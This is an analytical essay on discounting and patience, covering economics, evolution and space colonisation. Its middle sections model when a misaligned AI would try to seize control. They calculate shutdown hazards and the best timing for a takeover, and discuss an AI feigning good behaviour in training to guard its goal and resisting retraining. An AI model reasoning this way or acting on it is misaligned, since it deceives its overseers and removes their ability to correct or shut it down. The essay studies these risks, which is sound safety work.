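Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. With logarithmic utility, η is 1. If people discount at 1% and their consumption grows at 2% a year, interest should be 3% if η is 1 and 5% if η is 2. An individual owner can take the interest rate as given and use the rule to work out how fast its consumption should grow. When interest is 3% and η is 1, an owner who discounts at 1% should let its consumption grow by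 2% a year, and an owner who discounts at 5% should let it shrink by 2% a year.

The 3,000-fold gap depends heavily on η. Consumption grows at (r − ρ)/η, so with an η of 2 the two owners' growth rates differ by two percentage points a year instead of four, and after 200 years the patient one is only 55 times as rich. Faster economic growth would not make the gap widen faster, because both owners would earn the higher interest that came with it. If growth rose to 30% a year, for example, both would earn about 31%.

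Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and came from a weak imagination. Without discounting, his rule requires saving a large share of income. In his example, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300.

According to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, wages have so far limited how much patient owners could gain. Machines have needed workers, so when the rich accumulated more machines, interest fell and wages rose. If AI and robots could do all the work, extra capital would stay useful and this correction would stop. Almost everything would eventually belong to the biggest savers among those who were richest at the time of the change, or among their heirs. Trammell adds that a family that splurged its fortune could probably never recover, because it would have no wages with which to start again.

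A patient owner who invests badly can still end up with little. The winners in Trammell's analysis also invest roughly by the Kelly rule, which maximizes the average logarithm of wealth. Suppose a bet is equally likely to add 50% to the stake or take away 40%. The average gain is 5%, but an investor who stakes everything each time is left with 90% of the original sum after one win and one loss, and will almost certainly lose nearly everything over many rounds. A Kelly investor stakes a quarter of its wealth each time and gains about 0.6% a round in the long run.

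### Why some agents would rewrite their own preferences

An impatient agent that discounts exponentially, at a constant rate, has no reason to make itself more patient, even if it could. An owner with a 5% discount rate can foresee that in 200 years it will be poor compared with a more patient neighbour, but it values the extra consumption now more than the wealth it gives up later. Becoming more patient would make it carry out a plan that it now considers worse.

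An agent that discounts hyperbolically may change its plan as a reward gets closer. In the usual formula, it gives a reward t years away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls at first. Suppose k is 1 and the agent can choose between 100 units of energy in year 10 and 120 units in year 11. In year 0, the first option is worth 100/11, or about 9.1, and the second is worth 120/12, or 10, so the agent plans to wait for the larger amount. In year 10, however, the 100 units are available immediately and worth 100, while the 120 units are a year away and worth 60, so the agent takes the 100 units.

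In year 0 the agent can foresee this change of mind and regards it as a mistake. It therefore has reason to lock the energy away or, if it can edit its own program, to change how it will choose in year 10. An exponential agent with a 10% discount rate values the 120 units at about 109% of the 100 units in both years, so it has nothing to correct.

If the hyperbolic agent edited itself, it would want its later selves to keep the weights it now gives to each calendar date. Under those weights, year 11 counts about 8% less than year 10, and year 101 counts about 1% less than year 100. The edited agent would become more patient as the years passed, so the edit wouldn't necessarily turn it into an exponential agent.

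Ramsey noticed the same conflict between generations. Suppose people in 1928 applied a higher discount rate to the first fifty years than to later ones. They would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one, and might spend what their ancestors had meant them to save. People can't edit their descendants' preferences, but Trammell notes that a family trust can stop them from spending their inheritance quickly. He expects such arrangements to become more popular as splurging becomes more costly, and thinks AI agents may find it much easier than humans to commit themselves.

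### Where human impatience comes from

*Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (Rogers, 1994) proposes that kinship explains why people evolved to be as impatient as they are, even if patient owners tend to end up with more. A mother can use some food now or save it for her daughter, who will reach the mother's present age one generation later. The daughter carries half of her mother's genes, so saving the food spreads those genes as well as using it now only if saving at least doubles the benefit. With a generation of 28.9 years and no population growth, the implied interest rate is ln 2/28.9, or about 2.4% a year. Rogers also predicted that young adults would be especially impatient over short delays. He estimated that a 20-year-old woman should discount a benefit five years away at 5.9% a year, but one 20 years away at 3.2%.

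The match with real interest rates is probably a coincidence. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, agree with the general approach but show that the 2% figure doesn't follow. A 20-year-old mother saving for her newborn daughter would need the benefit to double in 20 years, which requires an interest rate of about 3.5%, while a 30-year-old mother would need it to double in 30 years, which requires about 2.3%. A market has only one rate, so it can't match both. In their own example, a daughter benefits most from help when she is younger than her mother was, and the interest rate then depends on how much food improves survival at each age.

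*The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) describes a different model, which needs no transfers between relatives. An animal that puts off having young may die first, and if the population is growing, offspring born later will also be a smaller share of it. When each animal's risks are independent of the others', evolution favours a discount rate equal to the death rate plus the population growth rate. For early humans, this sum seems too low to explain the discount rates of 12% to 20% that some studies find in people today. Annual mortality among hunter-gatherers runs from about 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty, and the human population hardly grew for most of its history.

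Robson and Samuelson suggest that shared dangers, such as epidemics and hard winters, explain part of the gap. As with the ruinous bet, a population that grows by half in good years and loses 40% in bad ones gains 5% in an average year but shrinks by about 5% a year in the long run. If the bad years affect all ages equally, evolution still favours the discount rate that would suit 5% growth, so the animals are more impatient than their actual growth and death rates would justify. If the dangers differ between ages, discount rates may also fall as an animal gets older. This does not make the animal change its mind as the hyperbolic agent does, because the rate depends on the animal's age and not on how far away the reward is.

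Most of this may not apply to software. In Rogers's formula, the part of the discount rate due to kinship disappears when the giver and receiver are genetically identical, as a program and its exact copy would be, but the part due to population growth remains. If copies were multiplying by 50% a year, a program would spread best by copying itself early, because early copies would have longer to multiply.

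### Whether long-term planners will take over

In *Long Views Are Coming*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that competition will eventually favour patience. If competition continues for long enough, he expects that some families, firms, cities or whole cultures will care about the distant future and plan for it effectively, and that these will come to dominate. In his account, planning horizons have lengthened very slowly. Predators plan over part of a chase, farmers learned to plan over a year to have grain for winter and seed for spring, and modern organizations manage modest plans over a few years.

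Hanson would welcome a shift toward long-term planning, because he thinks that short-sightedness is the world's biggest problem and that long-term planners would take more care to avoid extinction. Each group can start learning to plan further ahead without the others' agreement, because it gains by doing so. He also considers freeing some organizations from close human control and letting selection favor those that plan best. He admits that he is hesitant about creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living humans.

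His argument has to explain why long-term planners don't dominate already. A fortune that had grown four percentage points a year faster than others since the 1820s would now be 3,000 times larger relative to them. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that returns on investment have long been well above economic growth, so any group with a long view could have bought future influence cheaply. He considers three explanations. Genes may still control how much people discount the future, people may be so bad at long-term planning that groups have learned not to trust them with large reserves, or cultures may be slow to find methods that work. He leans towards the last. About 8% of world production goes into projects that cost over a billion dollars each, and these usually finish late, exceed their budgets and are worth less than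 they cost.

All of this suggests that caring about the future gives owners little advantage unless they can also plan well and find managers who won't steal from them. An AI that managed its own investments wouldn't need such managers, and it might plan better than people do.

### Waiting for information

Even an impatient agent may do better to wait if it expects to learn something. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave the standard account in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose an asset costs 100 and is worth either 150 or 70, with equal odds. An agent that buys it now gains 10 on average. If the agent can instead learn the value first and still buy at 100, it will buy only if the asset is worth 150. Its average gain is then 25, before discounting for the delay.

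If the agent waits a year, it will learn which value is correct. Half the time it will pay 100 for something worth 150 and gain 50, and otherwise it will buy nothing. The average gain is 25 a year from now, which is worth 25/1.1, or about 23, today if interest is 10%. That is more than double the average gain from buying at once, because waiting avoids the possible loss of 30. The agent would prefer to buy at once only if it discounted at more than 150% a year.

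The example assumes that the price and the two possible values stay the same and that the asset earns nothing in the meantime. If the asset earned more than about 13 in the first year, the agent should buy immediately. The purchase must also be hard to reverse, because an agent that could return a bad asset for a full refund would gain little by waiting. Finally, the agent must be able to learn more about the asset's value during the year. If the asset were certainly worth 110, waiting would only reduce the gain from 10 to 9.

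In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson used similar reasoning to argue that it was too early to put much effort into the risks of AI, since people would know more about the problem later and could meanwhile use the resources for something else. That is a good reason to wait only if people learn more in time to act on it.

### When owners can lose what they save

Both the Ramsey conjecture and the value of waiting assume that nobody takes the resources first. Ramsey thought the most serious omission from his theory was the possibility of wars and earthquakes, which destroy savings as well as interest. A war that halved every fortune would leave the ratios between them unchanged. But a patient owner has more for others to take, and so may face a higher risk of losing it.

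Suppose that thieves or invaders have a 2% chance each year of taking everything the patient owner has, and that the owner cares only about what it can consume before that happens. It adds this risk to its discount rate, so it spends 3% of its wealth each year instead of 1%. After also subtracting the 2% expected annual loss to theft or invasion, its expected wealth grows at r − 5%, the same rate as for a perfectly safe owner who discounts at 5%. A small danger that only savers face can therefore cancel a large advantage in patience. If both owners face the same 2% risk, the patient one still gains on the other while both survive, but each has less than a 2% chance of keeping its fortune for 200 years.

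Property is also secure only if someone can enforce the owner's rights. An agent like the one Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled would not respect the savings of a weaker owner. One reader of Trammell's essay objected that capital will probably end up belonging to AIs instead of the heirs of today's rich, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AIs will know more about them. If so, saving might do little to protect a human family's share.

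Governments can peacefully stop patient owners from taking over. Trammell favours a steep, progressive tax on capital if people want to limit inequality, although he expects owners to move their capital to countries that don't impose one. He also considers requiring owners to spend a minimum share of their assets. Charitable foundations in the United States must already spend 5% of their assets each year, which uses up all their growth if they earn 5%. If they earned 50%, they could obey the rule and still grow by 45% a year. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, show that less patient owners may permanently hold some of the capital when people keep entering the economy without any wealth.

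If a resource goes to whoever claims it first, a patient agent won't necessarily wait. In the example with the asset, an agent that thinks a rival has more than a 56% chance of buying it during the year should buy it now, despite the risk of a loss. Impatient agents can also gain by moving first when the spending benefits everyone. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021), the less patient funders of a shared project have an advantage because they pay for its early stages and the more patient funders pay later.

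A patient agent may gain the most from winning a race to claim resources. Suppose a piece of land will yield one unit of energy a year forever. An agent that discounts at 5% a year values the land at 20 units, and an agent that discounts at 1% values it at 100. If the land is unclaimed, the patient agent would use up to five times as much energy to claim it first, and the same reasoning applies to unclaimed galaxies. After winning the race, the agent might leave most of the energy unused for centuries.

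## Whether a misaligned AI would act early or wait

A misaligned AI that wanted to take control from people would have to decide when to try. An early attempt would probably fail, but someone might switch the AI off or replace it while it waited for better odds.

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy argues that a misaligned AI might wait decades before acting against people. A highly advanced AI might think very fast, but it would have no natural lifespan, so such a delay might matter little to it. Meanwhile, it could steadily gather resources and knowledge and earn people's trust. People would rely on it for more and more, including energy, finance, health care and policy advice, because it was convenient and made them richer. By the time it acted openly, they would have lost most of their ability to resist. Yampolskiy still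 considers a sudden takeover plausible, but thinks discussions of one overlook how much an AI could gain by planning over longer periods than people usually consider.

People's dependence on the AI would raise the chance that a takeover succeeds. It would also lower the hazard rate, because people hesitate to switch off a system that runs their hospitals. But even though an AI doesn't age, people could still delete it, as they often do with old software. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone shuts it down, an AI has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years. At 10% a year, the chance falls to 4%.

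### What delay costs

Developers may abandon a model because a better one is available or because the company has a new chief executive. They may also find out what the AI wants, although *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether people would be likely to detect a misaligned AI before it was in control. Or they may retrain the AI and change its goal. People might not care if training replaced one strange goal with another, but an AI that wanted paperclips would expect few paperclips from a later self that wanted stamps.

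An AI might try to protect its goal by doing well in training, since training has less to correct if the AI already behaves as its developers want. *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls this the classic goal-guarding story and finds that it depends on some non-obvious claims. The goal, or something close to it, has to survive even though training keeps modifying the model. Because the model behaves well whatever it wants, training doesn't push the goal in any particular direction, but nothing stops the goal from drifting either. The goal also has to be ambitious enough to make waiting worthwhile, which depends on the model's alternatives to waiting. A model that wants just one paperclip might still wait if it can't make any during training.

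Suppose training gradually changes an AI's goal, so that by the AI's present standards a later victory loses 10% of its value with each year of delay. This has about the same effect as adding 10 percentage points to the AI's discount rate. The AI may also stop minding the change before it is complete, because halfway through it judges by a half-changed goal, and the rest of the change looks small.

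Rival systems can give a misaligned AI a deadline when waiting would otherwise hurt it only gradually. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book about superintelligence, argues that an AI would want to stop people from creating competitors, and that this might force it to act prematurely. It also argues that an AI would prefer a faster plan, all else equal, because less can go wrong in a week than in a hundred years. With a hazard rate of 1% a year, a plan that takes a week has a 99.98% chance of finishing before the hazard strikes, and a plan that takes a century has a 37% chance. But all else is not equal in Yampolskiy's scenario, where the slow plan is much more likely to work if the AI lasts long enough to carry it out.

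The LessWrong question *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* argues that a misaligned AI of roughly human ability should try to defeat humanity despite poor odds, if it cares enough about success. Its testers might soon discard it, and more capable AIs with different goals would be on the way. A failed attempt would warn people of the danger. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals could leave the attempt to them, but the post suggests that developers could make shared goals unlikely by slightly changing each model's structure and random starting point.

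The forecast of early warnings depends on weak AIs deciding rationally when to act. Some might act too early and others might wait too long because they reason badly about their own future. An AI could be good at predicting the world and still be bad at this kind of reasoning, since training may never have tested it.

### A model of open conflict

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would gain from open conflict with the people who control it. Time passes in steps. The AI earns a reward r in every step in which it is running, and after each step there is a probability p that people shut it down for good. If it always cooperates, its expected discounted reward is

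V(cooperate) = r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Here γ(1 − p) combines the AI's patience with its chance of surviving a step. The AI can instead spend its first step taking control. It earns no reward in that step and pays a one-off cost C, but afterwards nobody can ever shut it down:

V(confront) = −C + γr/(1 − γ)

If r is 1, conflict pays whenever C is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

For an AI with a γ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, this is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. The AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to end the danger. An AI with a γ of 0.9 would never fight over the same danger, even if the conflict cost it nothing. It would expect 9 units from taking control and about 9.17 from cooperating. When conflict is free, the dividing line is

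γ* = (1 − √p)/(1 − p)

which is about 0.91 for a 1% danger. More patient AIs fight and less patient ones don't. This line depends on the assumption that taking control uses up a whole step. If the AI with a γ of 0.9 could take control and still earn its reward in that step, it would accept a cost of up to 0.83.

| Discount factor per step | Highest cost worth paying at 0.1% shutdown risk per step | At 1% | At 10% |
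|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | never pays | never pays | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 8.0 | 48.8 | 89.8 |
| 0.999 | 499 | 908 | 989 |

Saklakov then lets the human authorities respond, either by trusting the AI or by trying to shut it down first. If the AI would lose by fighting, and both sides know it, trust and cooperation can last. If the AI would gain or break even, the authorities do better to strike first, and the AI has no reason to cooperate while it waits for them to do so. Fear could make this worse. In the table, if nervous authorities raise the risk of shutdown from 1% to 10% per step, an AI with a γ of 0.99 will accept nearly twice the loss to escape it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls the same situation a security dilemma, in which each side's fear of the other makes conflict more likely. A lower risk of shutdown would make fighting less attractive to the AI, but it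 would leave people less protected if the AI turned out to be hostile anyway.

Saklakov's solution is alignment, which the model represents as an enormous cost of conflict, C. An AI that strongly objected to harming people would include that harm in C and never fight.

Saklakov also makes a broader claim, that a misaligned AI would take control for almost any reward function. This claim draws on Turner and colleagues' theorem about avoiding shutdown, but it is hard to reconcile with the table, where impatient AIs accept the danger. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also points out that survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them combined. An AI that wanted both to make paperclips and to obey its operators would make more paperclips by resisting shutdown, but it would be disobeying its operators.

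The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability q, and the AI earns nothing more after a failure, then with a γ of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, taking control is worth 99q − C, compared with 50.25 for cooperating. Even if C, the cost of conflict, is zero, the AI needs at least about a 51% chance of success for taking control to be worth more. Arguments that a misaligned AI would fight often assume that it could win easily, and without that assumption its choice is much less obvious.

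Finally, Saklakov assumes that the cost of conflict and the risk of shutdown never change. An AI that would gain by fighting later would then gain more by fighting now, so it fights in the first step or never. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made success more likely or less costly. The AI that Yampolskiy describes waits for such an advantage.

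### When the odds improve

Suppose an AI has one attempt and gets nothing unless it succeeds. Let P(t) be the chance of success if it tries after t years. With a discount rate ρ and a hazard rate h, an attempt at time t is worth e^(−(ρ + h)t) × P(t) to the AI now. If the odds improve quickly at first and then more slowly, this value is highest when

P′(t)/P(t) = ρ + h

The left side is the percentage growth rate of the chance of success, and the right side is the percentage rate at which delay reduces the value of success. A forester with a single stand of trees uses a similar rule, felling them once the timber's value grows no faster than money in the bank.

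As an illustration, let P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10). The chance of success is zero at the start, 9.5% after one year and 63% after ten, and it approaches certainty. Its growth rate is 0.1/(e^(t/10) − 1), so the best moment is

t = 10 × ln(1 + 0.1/(ρ + h))

| Discount rate plus hazard rate | Best moment | Chance of success at that moment | Chance of lasting until then and succeeding, if the whole rate is hazard |
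|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 years | 91% | 72% |
| 5% | 11 years | 67% | 38% |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 1.8 years | 17% | 7% |

Nobody knows the real curve, and a different one would change the figures a lot. But they show how Yampolskiy and those who expect early attempts could both be right about different AIs. An AI that developers are likely to replace within a year or two would do better to try early, though it would probably fail, while one that is widely trusted and in little danger of being replaced can wait.

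Under this curve, an AI that was not impatient and faced no danger would never act, because waiting another year would always improve its odds slightly. Yampolskiy's AI would therefore act only if it were at least a little impatient or faced some danger, or if its odds stopped improving at some point.

In Saklakov's model, a higher risk of shutdown can turn a cooperative AI hostile. The AI in the table, by contrast, is hostile from the start, and a higher risk makes it try sooner but succeed less often. If the hazard rate rises from 5% to 50%, its overall chance of taking control falls from 38% to 7%. So whether people should want a misaligned AI to face a higher risk of shutdown depends partly on whether it would otherwise have cooperated.

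If people strengthen their defences faster than the AI gains ability, its chance of success, P(t), falls and the AI should act at once or give up. A fixed deadline can also make it act sooner. An AI with a combined rate of 5% would normally wait 11 years, but if it knew that a rival would replace it in three, it would do best to try just before then, with a 26% chance of success. An AI that was unsure of its odds would have a further reason to wait, because, like the investor deciding whether to buy an asset, it might learn in time that the gamble was a bad one.

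### Getting something without a fight

An AI has options besides attacking and hiding. People seldom consider conquering the world, because most get more of what they want by working, trading and persuading. A misaligned AI that was weaker than the rest of the world combined might offer its services in exchange for something it wanted, or ask for legal rights and use them. It could also argue openly for its goals. Its arguments might go on influencing people even if its developers later deleted it, so a shutdown would set back open advocacy less than it would a secret plan.

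The Effective Altruism Forum post *partial value takeover without world takeover* observes that people have wanted very different things in different periods, including opera, rock music, big communal houses and quiet flats. An AI might therefore get part of what it wanted through a change in human tastes, without any conflict.

Trade can also be worth more than theft, because a thief can take only what already exists. If people responded to robbery by producing only what they needed to live on, there would soon be little left to steal. A patient AI might do better to pay for goods in advance. This incentive protects people only while the AI needs what they produce.

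Income from cooperation is easy to add to the illustration. Let a successful takeover be worth 1, and suppose the AI earns s a year until it makes its attempt. A failed attempt ends the income, and a successful one replaces it. The best moment then comes when

P′(t) + s = (ρ + h) × P(t)

With a combined rate of 5%, an AI that earns nothing attempts a takeover after 11 years. If it earns 2% of the value of a takeover each year, it waits 16 years, and if it earns 4%, 27 years. If it earns 5%, it never tries, because earning that much indefinitely is worth as much to it as a takeover that is certain to succeed.

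A patient AI that felt safe would settle for less. With a combined rate of 1%, an income of 1% a year would be enough, as long as the AI trusted people to keep providing it. But these incomes are percentages of what the AI would gain by taking over. An AI that wanted a comfortable data centre might get most of what it wanted through trade. If it wanted to turn whole galaxies into paperclips, people could probably offer it only a tiny fraction of what it hoped to gain.

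### Whether an agent must mind losing its goal

Retraining gives an AI a reason to hurry only if the AI objects to having a different goal afterwards. Bostrom expects most agents to protect their final goals, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality doesn't require this.

One argument starts from the difference between choosing suitable means to an end and having good reasons for the end itself. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on the first, and an agent fails at that when it doesn't take the means required for a goal it has. But an agent that gives up a goal today isn't failing at that goal today, and tomorrow the goal is no longer its own. On this argument, giving up a goal never makes the agent fail at a goal it still has.

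A critic quoted in the LessWrong discussion *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. If she doesn't press it, she does nothing wrong by leaving the wall alone on the second day, since she no longer cares about painting it. The critic says her mistake was deciding not to press the button when she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one otherwise.

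Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that an agent shouldn't normally deprive itself of the means to its goals, but make an exception when it gives up the goal itself. The critic answers that an agent is irrational if it neglects a necessary means to its goal, whether or not it still has the goal when the failure arrives. The critic's position seems to fit the ordinary idea of wanting something better, because someone who wants a blue wall usually wants the wall to be blue on Wednesday, not just to avoid disappointment that day.

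Much of the disagreement comes down to how an agent evaluates its future. Some of the replies on LessWrong express it with two formulas. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, and V_t the values that the agent has at that time. One kind of agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ V_0(s_t)

and so judges every future state by the values it has now. Since a change of goal would lead it to act against those values, it has a reason to prevent the change. Another kind maximizes the expected value of

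Σ V_t(s_t)

and judges each state by whatever values it will have then. That agent has no reason to protect its present goal. If it could, it would give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy.

A short-sighted agent may also let its goal change. Suppose two actions each make ten paperclips today, but one also makes the agent value cakes instead of paperclips. An agent that counts only today's paperclips has no preference between them. If it also cares about tomorrow's paperclips, it will avoid the action that changes its goal.

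These differences could greatly affect how long an AI waits. Suppose the AI in the illustration has a combined discount and hazard rate of 5%, and expects retraining to make a later victory less valuable to its present goal, at a further 45% a year. If it judges the future by its present goal, its total rate is 50% and it does best to act after 1.8 years. If it doesn't mind its goal changing, the rate stays at 5% and it can wait 11 years. The AI would also lose this extra reason to hurry if developers stopped retraining it and it expected them not to start again.

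Which kind of agent developers will build is an empirical question. One commenter on LessWrong expects AIs to protect their values, because people roughly work this way, current AIs seem to do so to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. One of the paper's authors replied that this is plausible but relies on evidence about particular kinds of mind. The paper disputes the claim that any rational agent, however alien, would protect its goals just because it is rational.

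## Whether to hurry to distant galaxies

An agent that already controls its home planet still has a deadline for gathering distant resources, because the expansion of space carries galaxies apart, and more distant galaxies recede faster. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) defines the "affectable universe" as the region that something leaving Earth today could reach at the speed of light. This region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe.

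The reachable region of the universe has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances, and that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about 3/16.5 billion, or roughly one part in five billion, which amounts to about three galaxies. In 150 billion years, only the Local Group, a cluster of 55 galaxies held together by gravity, will remain within reach.

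An agent has to reach a galaxy before the deadline to gather the galaxy's resources, but it can then save them for later. It will eventually lose contact with its colonies in other groups of galaxies.

Ord's figures assume that dark energy, which accelerates the expansion of the universe, stays constant. If it grew stronger, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving patient agents with much less time. If it weakened enough, there would be no limit to the number of galaxies an agent could reach.

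### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate what it would take to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. In their scenario, machines first dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels and take five years to turn each batch of rock into new collectors, which then power more mining. Growth is exponential, so dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.

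Electromagnetic launchers then fire the probes, which need fuel only to slow down at the other end. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator that can build copies of itself from local rock. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn weighing one gram can already build an oak tree. They compare three kinds of braking rocket:

| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the launch energy |
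|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

These counts are lower than Ord's, partly because Armstrong and Sandberg include only bright galaxies and partly because their probes coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light gets 86% further if it stops every billion years to accelerate again. It could then reach more than six times the volume.

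The weakest assumptions concern fuel efficiency and dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of an exploding grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the furthest galaxies, and round this up to 40. But the number rises exponentially with the density of dust, so with ten times as much dust, their formula gives hundreds of trillions of probes per galaxy.

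A heavier replicator would be less of a problem. If it weighed 500 tonnes, collecting the energy would take about 750 to 11,400 years, depending on the rocket. In 11,400 years, about 35,000 of 20 billion galaxies would pass out of reach. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) treats such probes as feasible and discusses what they should do next.

### What a delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts the possible human lives lost to delay. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has 10^13 stars, and that each could power 10^42 computing operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations per second, the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated people at once. Each century of delay would then lose 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 every second. Even if only biological humans count,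 with ten billion living around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion possible lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that people who want as many good lives as possible should put safety first, even though the argument seems to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people can realistically affect lasts years or decades. He estimates that reducing the risk of never expanding by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand at all.

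Bostrom counts the energy wasted as stars burn, whereas Ord counts the galaxies that move out of reach. Ord thinks the wasted starlight may be insignificant, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. A civilization that dropped matter into black holes might recover 5.7% of the matter's mass as energy.

Ord's yearly loss makes it easy to calculate when waiting pays. Suppose an agent has a chance p of succeeding if it launches now, and a chance p′ if it launches after D years. For delays up to about 100 million years, waiting gives it more galaxies on average if

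p′ × (1 − D/5,000,000,000) > p

A delay of a million years costs 0.02% of the galaxies, so any larger proportional gain in the chance of success repays it. For an agent that starts with a 50% chance:

| Delay | Galaxies lost | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 50.00001% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 50.01% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 51% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 62.5% |
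| 10 billion years | 80% | impossible |

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects "a grand strategy of haste" for these reasons. Waiting can also be worthwhile if it leads to faster ships. The volume an agent can reach depends on the cube of its speed, so travelling faster by one part in 15 billion makes up for a year's delay.

The calculation leaves out the risk of disaster during the wait. If a civilization has a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying itself, its expected loss from that risk is 5,000 times its loss from the expansion of space. A delay then makes sense only if the civilization uses the time to lower its overall risk. Armstrong and Sandberg mention supernovae and wars as reasons to spread out early. But a few colonies around other stars would protect against many such disasters, so these dangers are a weaker reason to rush to distant galaxies.

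Bostrom's conclusion also changes for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Someone alive today can benefit from space settlement only if the technology to keep them alive arrives before they die. People with this view have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that everyone now living dies of old age first.

An agent that is even slightly impatient would have little reason to travel this far. Reaching half of the affectable galaxies takes 30 billion years even at light speed. An agent that discounts at one part in a billion per year would value a reward that far in the future at about one ten-trillionth of the same reward now. For the reward to keep 37% of its value, the discount rate would have to be one part in 30 billion per year, a sixth of the rate at which galaxies are moving out of reach. An agent that discounts only subjective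 time could avoid this loss by staying dormant on the way.

A lone agent that wants most of the reachable universe has reason to hurry if waiting is dangerous or brings no benefit. If its technology will never improve and it has nothing more to learn, it loses three galaxies for each year it waits.

### When a later ship arrives first

A faster ship that leaves later may overtake a traveller who leaves early. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, describes the resulting incentive trap, in which people may keep putting off a voyage because they expect better ships. He also shows that there is a best time to leave.

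Suppose a trip takes 100 years today and the speed of ships doubles every 20 years. A ship that leaves in year t arrives in year

t + 100 × 2^(−t/20)

| Year of departure | Length of trip | Year of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 years | 100 |
| 20 | 50 years | 70 |
| 36 | 29 years | 65 |
| 60 | 12.5 years | 72.5 |
| 80 | 6 years | 86 |

If speeds double every 20 years, the best time to leave is when the trip would take 20/ln 2, or about 29 years, whatever the distance. At that point, waiting another year would shorten the trip by one year. Travellers whose trip is already shorter than that should leave at once. If speeds doubled only every 70 years, even a 100-year trip would not be worth delaying. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) discusses a paper by Heller that includes the effects of relativity and finds a speed above which travellers need not worry about faster ships overtaking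 them.

Kennedy's example is a six-light-year journey to Barnard's Star. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that, with growth of 1.4% a year, travellers should leave in about 635 years, when the trip would take 145 years. In the final paragraph of his paper, which Centauri Dreams also quotes, Kennedy advises against waiting longer in the hope of a breakthrough. He thinks overall growth combines progress in so many fields that one discovery is unlikely to change it suddenly. The best departure date depends heavily on this forecast about technology.

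Small improvements in speed matter more over longer distances. On a journey of a billion light years, travelling at 99.9% of light speed instead of 99% saves about 9 million years. In Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes at 99% of light speed also reach 36 times as many galaxies as probes at 50%. Even if the faster probes took 10 billion years to develop, they would still reach about seven times as many. A lone agent could also send slow probes now and faster ones later, since it loses little if the later probes overtake the earlier ones.

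### Racing a neighbour

Being overtaken matters much more if the faster ship belongs to a rival. In *Space races*, Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place. He assumes that neither can gain by seizing what the other has claimed, because the owner could destroy the resources first.

If each group can see the other's plans, the one with more resources wins by sending a slightly faster probe to every place the other is aiming for. The weaker group might concentrate on a few targets, but the stronger group could do the same. The weaker group's best hope may be to launch early and in secret.

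A head start helps most with nearby targets. If one group sends a ship to a star 100 light years away at 99% of light speed, a rival leaving a year later must travel at 99.99% to catch up. For a galaxy a billion light years away, the rival needs to be faster by only about a billionth of the speed of light.

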